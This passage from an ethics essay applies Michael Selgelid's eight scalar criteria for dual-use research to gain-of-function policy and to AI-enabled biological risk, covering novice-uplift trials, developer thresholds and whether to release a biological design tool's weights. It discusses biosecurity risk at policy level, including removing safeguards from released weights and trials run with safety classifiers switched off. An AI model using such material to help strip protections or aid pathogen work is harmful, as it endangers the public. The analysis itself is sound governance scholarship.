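Clarke objects to the strong version because the alternatives are usually dangerous too. Under it, a country short of electricity can't build nuclear plants because of the risk of accidents, can't burn more coal because of climate change, and can't ration power because of the risk of unrest. It would also forbid both H5N1 research, because a pandemic could start in a laboratory, and abandoning that research, because one could start naturally. People seldom notice the contradiction because they think about one danger at a time. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, which caused an estimated 350 extra road deaths in three months, more than the 266 people who died aboard the four hijacked planes.

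The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes avoiding only catastrophes that are sufficiently likely. Selgelid finds this more plausible but points out that somebody still has to decide how likely and how catastrophic an outcome must be to count, and that proceeding and refraining may both exceed the limit. In his own example, a rule against any 5% chance of ten million deaths would forbid both.

Clarke is most critical of a version of the precautionary principle that Frida Kuhlau and colleagues wrote for dual-use biology. It obliges scientists to take "precautious measures" where there is serious and credible concern about harm. Clarke says that this either adds nothing to ordinary cost-benefit analysis or, on a stricter reading, leads to the same contradictions. This seems right, although Clarke also mentions Douglas's suggestion that the principle may be meant as a special reminder to scientists,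 because their community has a tradition of denying responsibility for how others use its knowledge.

### Eight criteria that come in degrees

Selgelid's alternative grew partly out of the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's principle that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk. Others may override this right only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Strictly applied, the principle might forbid most science, since people in poor countries share the risks but get fewer of the benefits. Selgelid would instead say that imposing a risk is acceptable *to the degree that* the system is fair and benefits those exposed.

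He treats all eight of his criteria in the same way. They are scalar, which means that a study can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree:

- Research imperative: how important the research question is. The riskier the study, the more important its question needs to be.
- Proportionality: how confident we can be that the study will answer its question and that the benefits to public health will exceed the risks.
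- Minimization of risks: how confident we can be that no safer research would do as much good, and whether the scientists have taken reasonable steps to make the study itself safer.
- Manageability of risks: how well existing safeguards could control the harm if something went wrong.
- Justice: how fairly the risks and benefits fall on different people, and whether anyone would compensate the victims. A rich country that funds risky work should help to protect people in countries with weak health systems.
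- Good governance, or democracy: how far decisions reflect the public's values and attitude to risk.
- Evidence: how much is known about the risks, the benefits, safer methods and the public's values. Reviewers may sometimes need classified intelligence about possible attackers.
- International outlook and engagement: how far other countries accept the research, and how seriously the government has consulted them.

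The verdict is clear for a study that does well on all eight criteria or badly on all eight, but most studies would fall somewhere between. Selgelid avoids pass marks because he doubts that there is an exact point at which a risk becomes "manageable" or a question "important". Strict cutoffs could also exclude too much, since doing well on one criterion can sometimes make up for doing badly on another. For example, a study with risks that we couldn't fully control might still be worth doing if it addressed a natural threat that was worse and even harder to control.

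He also points out that refusing to fund a study needs less justification than censoring it. A refusal may only mean that public money has better uses, whereas censorship interferes directly with free speech. The US health department had decided to fund gain-of-function work only if it expected the results to be published, so it couldn't fund a study that was too dangerous to publish.

### Can the criteria decide a hard case?

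Reviewers will rarely argue about the studies at the two ends. They need help with the ones in the middle, but Selgelid gives no weights for trading one criterion against another. Without weights, a study is certain to rank above another only if it is at least as good on every criterion. If the eight rankings were unrelated, one of two studies would be ahead on all eight in only 1 of 128 comparisons. In practice the rankings will be related, but they will still often conflict.

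The criteria also overlap. Proportionality already involves comparing benefits with risks, and both depend on how important the question is, how safe the method is and how manageable an accident would be. A reviewer who simply added up eight scores would count some things twice. It is also hard to see how some criteria could offset others, such as how wide public consultation could make up for a leaking laboratory.

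Selgelid concedes that intermediate cases may have no clear right answer, and argues that a formula would do no better because it would contain disputed values. Since experts have no special authority over those values, he wants decisions to be based on the public's values. He recommends public deliberation, social research into what people think on reflection, and perhaps a wider role for the NSABB. His model is the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which publicly reviewed difficult gene-transfer experiments on human subjects.

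Public consultation is a good answer to who should choose the weights, but it doesn't settle what they should be. Citizens disagree too, and most victims of a pandemic would live outside the country that held the consultation. Selgelid doubts that public review of individual gain-of-function proposals is wise, because it could spread dangerous information. Consulting people on the trade-offs in advance would be more practical. In his H5N1 example, refraining leads to 340,000 more expected deaths but avoids a 0.1% chance of a billion deaths or more. A citizens' panel could say whether that trade-off is worth making without seeing any laboratory methods, and reviewers could then apply the answer consistently.

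Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, propose simplifying the assessment by letting the importance of the scientific question determine how much risk is acceptable. Finding out whether an animal virus can spread between mammals might justify a gain-of-function experiment, but finding out whether HIV can be given a new way to spread would not. This gives reviewers a place to start, but an important question doesn't justify a dangerous experiment if a safer one would be nearly as useful.

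### Alternative experiments and US policy

Nicholas Evans found this weakness in the rules that the US government eventually adopted. The NSABB made its recommendations in 2016, citing Selgelid's paper. The White House issued guidance based on them in 2017, and the health department ended the pause that December with a framework containing the same principles. Like Selgelid's criteria there were eight, but a project had to satisfy all of them:

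- independent experts have found the project scientifically sound;
- the pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic;
- the potential benefits justify the risks;
- no feasible, equally effective and safer method could address the same question;
- the scientists and their institution can work safely and respond to accidents;
- they will communicate the results responsibly;
- the funding arrangements allow continuing oversight;
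- the project is ethically justifiable.

Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, argues that the fourth principle excludes almost nothing. Changing the method usually changes the question slightly, so a scientist can nearly always say that no other method addresses the same question, even though a different question may serve public health just as well. Gryphon found gain-of-function experiments uniquely useful for only 9 of 24 scientific and public health goals in influenza research, and for 3 of 13 in coronavirus research.

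In Evans's example, one experiment has a 90% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 10 million people and a 0.01% chance of causing a pandemic that kills a billion, for an expected gain of 8.9 million lives. A safer alternative has the same probabilities of saving 9.9 million people and killing 10 million, so its expected gain is 9,000 lives greater. The first experiment passes a test of whether benefits exceed risks, but the second is the better choice. Selgelid's minimization criterion would not select the second either, because it favours a safer study only if that study is equally beneficial. Reviewers need to compare the overall balance of risk and benefit across the available experiments, as Evans recommends.

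The American approach improves on Selgelid's in one way, because it doesn't let an important question compensate for a laboratory that is unable to work safely. But "credible", "feasible" and "justify" are all matters of degree, so reviewers still have to decide where to draw each line, a difficulty Selgelid predicted. A reasonable combination would set a firm minimum for laboratory safety and weigh everything else by degree.

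In May 2024 the White House published a single policy to replace the 2017 framework and the separate rules on dual-use research from 6 May 2025. The day before that date, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order directed agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, such as China, and in others without adequate oversight, and to suspend it in the United States until the new policy was ready. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

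The order moved policy further from Selgelid's spectrum because it suspended a whole category of work, regardless of how important or carefully designed a particular study was. The category covers research that could have significant consequences for society and that seeks *or achieves* any of seven outcomes, which are similar to the National Research Council's experiments of concern. One outcome is making a vaccine less effective, so the definition would probably have covered the mousepox experiment once the scientists had their result.

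## Applying Selgelid's tests to AI and AI-enabled biological risk

The American rules were written for laboratory experiments. An AI model can now do part of the same work on a computer, such as predicting which changes would help a virus escape immunity, and the people who build it may never handle a virus. Selgelid appears to have published nothing on AI. His later work includes a 2022 article on regulation and scientific autonomy, listed in Exaly's *List of Publications by Year* (2024), and a chapter on public health, Selgelid and Jamrozik's *Ethics of Infectious Disease Control* (2025). Other writers have extended dual-use ethics to AI and reached their own conclusions.

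### From experiments to models

In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) look for a counterpart in language models to each of the NSABB's seven categories of worrying experiments. For example, they compare making a vaccine ineffective to generating text that watermarks and fact-checking fail to catch. The counterpart to expanding the range of species a pathogen infects is a fall in cost that lets more people launch an attack. They conclude that research on powerful generative AI is dual-use research of concern, but they don't want to prohibit it.

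These are loose metaphors, because a pathogen's host range determines who gets sick, while a model's cost determines who can do harm. More seriously, the category now covers everything from translation software to spam, so it doesn't help a reviewer choose which projects need a closer look. Resnik had the same worry about broad definitions in biology. *Thorny Roses*, by Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, offers language researchers a checklist and a narrower definition, limited to intentional harmful reuse.

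Grinbaum and Adomaitis are more useful on institutions. They cite Selgelid's doubts about scientists' ability to assess security risks, and add that AI developers are private companies with risky products to promote. That is a stronger conflict of interest than a virologist's wish to publish. They point out that governments control dual-use research mainly through funding, and most large developers don't depend on government money. Review at the funding stage would therefore miss most language models, though it could cover biological models built in universities with public grants.

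Seumas Miller, Selgelid's co-author on the 2007 article, has since proposed a much stricter definition of dual use. In *Cybersecurity, Ethics, and Collective Responsibility* (2024), Miller and Bossomaier count a technology as dual use only if it can serve both very beneficial and very harmful purposes on a large scale, a single use can cause the harm, its makers intended good, and they could typically have foreseen the harm. Under this definition, a computer worm that drives trucks into crowds would qualify, but social media does not, because communication is not itself a weapon.

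On this definition, a chatbot would probably not be dual use, because someone else has to turn its answers into a weapon. An AI tool that designs proteins might be excluded for the same reason. This is hard to reconcile with Miller and Bossomaier's insistence that a good definition must include gain-of-function research, which also produces knowledge that someone else has to use. It seems better to treat the extra steps as a reason to lower the estimated probability of harm than as a reason to exclude the technology from the definition.

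*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, a 2025 article in *PLOS Computational Biology* by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, stays closer to biology. It starts from the kinds of experiment that US policy already singles out and describes what an AI model would have to do to replace or speed up each one. Thomas Inglesby, a co-author, had earlier worked with Lipsitch to estimate the risk of laboratory accidents.

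Pannu and colleagues draw two lessons from the oversight of laboratories. The first is that evaluators should test what a model can do, because a list of forbidden pathogens soon goes out of date and gives false reassurance. The second is that evaluators should start with anything that could help cause a pandemic, since a transmissible virus keeps spreading while a toxin harms only the people it reaches. At the time, researchers had fully achieved and validated only one of the capabilities the paper gives as examples, which was generating versions of a virus that evade immunity.

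### Language models and biological design tools

Biological design tools and general language models may add to biological risk in different ways. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, introduced the term "biological design tool" for a model trained on biological data that can help design proteins or other biological agents. These tools mostly help people who already have skills and equipment, and they may make the worst possible attack worse. General language models may make familiar kinds of attack more likely, because they mostly help people who lack those skills.

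Sandbrink's example of the second danger is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons. Its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology but made basic mistakes, and an AI assistant might have corrected some of them. Sandbrink acknowledges that the cult also failed for other reasons.

Of Selgelid's decision rules, expected utility counts both dangers, whereas maximin ignores how likely an attack is. If a language model let a thousand more people attempt an attack that was already possible, the worst case would stay the same, so someone following maximin would have no objection to the model. This is a good reason not to use maximin alone here.

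Language models and biological design tools are becoming harder to tell apart. Pannu and colleagues describe efforts to let people operate design tools by talking to a chatbot, and Sandbrink expected that language models further trained on biological data could become the most powerful design tools.

### How much language models help novices

The best evidence on uplift, or how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other means available, comes from a laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly split them into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Over eight weeks, participants worked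 alone on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had safety training but no instruction in the methods.

Four of the 77 people with the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the success rate without the models to more than two and a half times that rate.

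The models did help with parts of the work. Among people with models, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Even so, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

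Written tests had suggested a much larger benefit. According to a co-investigator's post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Novices with language models also do far better than novices with only the internet on biological problems they can solve at a computer. Much of that advantage disappeared when people had to handle cells and choose reagents.

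*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes Active Site's own trial as the largest and longest of its kind. The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists in two months, but much weaker evidence about today's models, which are far more capable. The researchers switched off the safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could do, not how well the classifiers worked. It involved neither experts nor design tools. Pannu and colleagues knew of no published independent biosecurity assessment of any model trained on biological sequences or structures.

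### Developers' thresholds

Developers have had to decide how much uplift is too much, and Pannu and colleagues quote two early thresholds, from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework reserved its highest risk level for models that could, among other things, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or give anyone meaningful help in making a known one. Anthropic's threshold was a 25% gain in accuracy on advanced questions relevant to bioweapons, compared with using Google alone.

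Anthropic's figure is easier to apply, but the laboratory trial suggests that people can answer many more questions correctly and still fail at the practical work. A company relying on the figure would probably add protections too early, which is safer than adding them too late. Selgelid's objection to cutoffs also applies, since a model that scores 24% is hardly safer than one that scores 25%. But a company needs some point at which it will act, and a number fixed in advance is harder to explain away when a launch is due.

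His objection to self-government applies even better to AI companies, because the company sets the threshold, designs the test and grades it. Anthropic had not disclosed its exact questions, and some companies say they keep their evaluations private because the contents could help an attacker. That is a fair reason, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the result. Pannu and colleagues suggest a secure system through which developers could share evaluations with one another and with their governments. Officials with access to intelligence could then contribute the knowledge of possible attackers that Selgelid thought journal editors lacked.

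Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer can filter requests, limit who may use the model, or try to remove dangerous knowledge from it after training. A developer can also leave worrying data out of the training, as the makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, did. This is close to Miller and Selgelid's "designing-in ethics", but a model trained without data on dangerous viruses is probably less useful for making vaccines against them.

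### Should a developer release a design tool's weights?

Suppose a developer has built a design tool that predicts how a virus will change to escape immunity. Vaccine makers could use it to prepare for the next strain, and an attacker could use it to look for a strain that vaccines don't stop. This is much like the mousepox problem, except that the dangerous result is software. The developer could publish the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it), keep them on its own servers and let approved scientists send requests, or release nothing. Selgelid has not discussed such a case, and he might not accept this extrapolation of his eight criteria.

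The research imperative is strong, because vaccines that match the next strain could save many lives. But this is mainly a reason to give vaccine scientists the tool, and a much weaker reason to release its weights publicly.

Proportionality is harder to judge. Open release offers the largest benefit, since any laboratory could adapt the tool to its own virus, but it also carries the largest risk. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) points out that a publication can help both those who want to misuse a technology and those trying to stop them, and that AI researchers have borrowed ideas about disclosure from computer security. Those ideas don't transfer well to this tool. A software company can often fix a published flaw in days, whereas a new vaccine takes months at best and then has to reach billions of people.

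Screened access would do slightly less good, because approval takes time and some scientists would want to modify the model itself. This counts somewhat against it under the minimization of risks test. It can still be the better option if reviewers instead compare the overall balance of risks and benefits, as Evans recommends.

The options differ most clearly in manageability. Nobody can take back published weights, just as a journal cannot take back a published method, and Sandbrink warns that people can then remove the developer's safeguards. A developer that keeps the weights private and hosts the model can watch for suspicious requests, cut off a user or withdraw the tool. Hosting also avoids many of the drawbacks of the limited publication that Miller and Selgelid proposed, because other scientists can test the model's predictions against their own data.

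Justice counts partly in favour of open release. Sandbrink worries that exclusive access could entrench social inequality, and a laboratory in a poor country may struggle to get approval for access. Yet people in countries with weak health systems would also suffer most in a pandemic. Giving their laboratories free accounts and computing time would solve much of the problem of unequal access, but almost no developer could afford to compensate the victims of a pandemic.

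All three options do badly on good governance if the developer decides alone. According to Pannu and colleagues, academic incentives favour open release, and the EU's AI Act exempts models used exclusively for research. In January 2025 the US government revoked an order that had required developers to report the largest models trained on biological sequences. An independent authority like the one in Miller and Selgelid's fourth option could provide the missing oversight, provided it also covered privately funded work.

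The evidence is limited and difficult to improve safely. To find out whether a predicted strain escapes immunity, someone has to make it, and that may be gain-of-function research. A developer that holds no pathogens can't cause a laboratory accident, but testing its model's predictions in a laboratory brings that risk back. The US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which would measure the same predictive ability without making anything dangerous.

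As for international engagement, weights posted in one country are available everywhere within minutes, so open release creates risks for countries that nobody has consulted. Screened access creates less risk for them, but a company in California is badly placed to judge which foreign laboratories to trust.

On balance, the developer should begin with screened access. It can publish the weights later if the tool turns out to be harmless, but it can't return to screened access after publishing them. The strength of this case depends on the numbers, as an invented example shows. Suppose open release would save 100,000 lives through better vaccines but add a probability p of an attack that kills 20 million people. Suppose also that screened access would keep 80% of the benefit and remove 90% of the added risk.

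| | Open release | Screened access | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved by better vaccines | 100,000 | 80,000 | 0 |
| Added chance of an attack | p | 0.1p | 0 |
| Expected deaths from an attack | 20 million × p | 2 million × p | 0 |

Open release has the best expected result if p is below about 0.11%, no release does if p is above 4%, and screened access does in between. Careless screening that removed only half the risk would be best only between 0.2% and 0.8%, a much narrower range.

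A general language model is harder to assess in this way because it has no single research question whose importance reviewers could weigh. Grinbaum and Adomaitis note that it also has no specific purpose against which to measure its benefits. Withholding the model because it can provide information about viruses would take it away from programmers and translators too. Filtering a small class of biological requests barely affects those users, so hosted access with filters is an easier choice for a general model than screening every user.

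### The case for doubting the danger

Sceptics can argue that p is tiny, in which case the developer should publish the weights. Very few people want to cause a pandemic. Turning a design into a virus takes practical work, and the laboratory trial shows how much novices struggle with such work even with a chatbot's help. Pannu and colleagues concede that a shortage of data on what biological sequences do is holding the models back. Sandbrink himself called the risks largely speculative in 2023 and described terrorism with an AI-designed pathogen as a low-probability scenario.

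These are good reasons to reject confident predictions of disaster. They are less reassuring about this tool, because the people most able to misuse it would be trained scientists or a state programme, who already have the practical skills the novices lacked. Even a low probability of disaster could still exceed the threshold of about one in 900.

A better objection to restriction is that it may not last. In 2019 OpenAI at first held back the largest version of its GPT-2 text generator, but two master's students soon built a copy and put it online. If a rival is about to publish an equivalent design tool, screened access provides only a short delay. That delay could still be useful, as Douglas said of the bird flu pause, but only if somebody uses it to prepare.

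The sceptics' point about laboratory work suggests another safeguard. Turning a design into a virus requires synthetic DNA, and Sandbrink recommends that governments make suppliers screen customers' orders, as some already do voluntarily. Like the licensing of synthesis machines that Miller and Selgelid proposed, screening applies to any design, including one from a model whose weights are already public. It would have to improve as design tools do.
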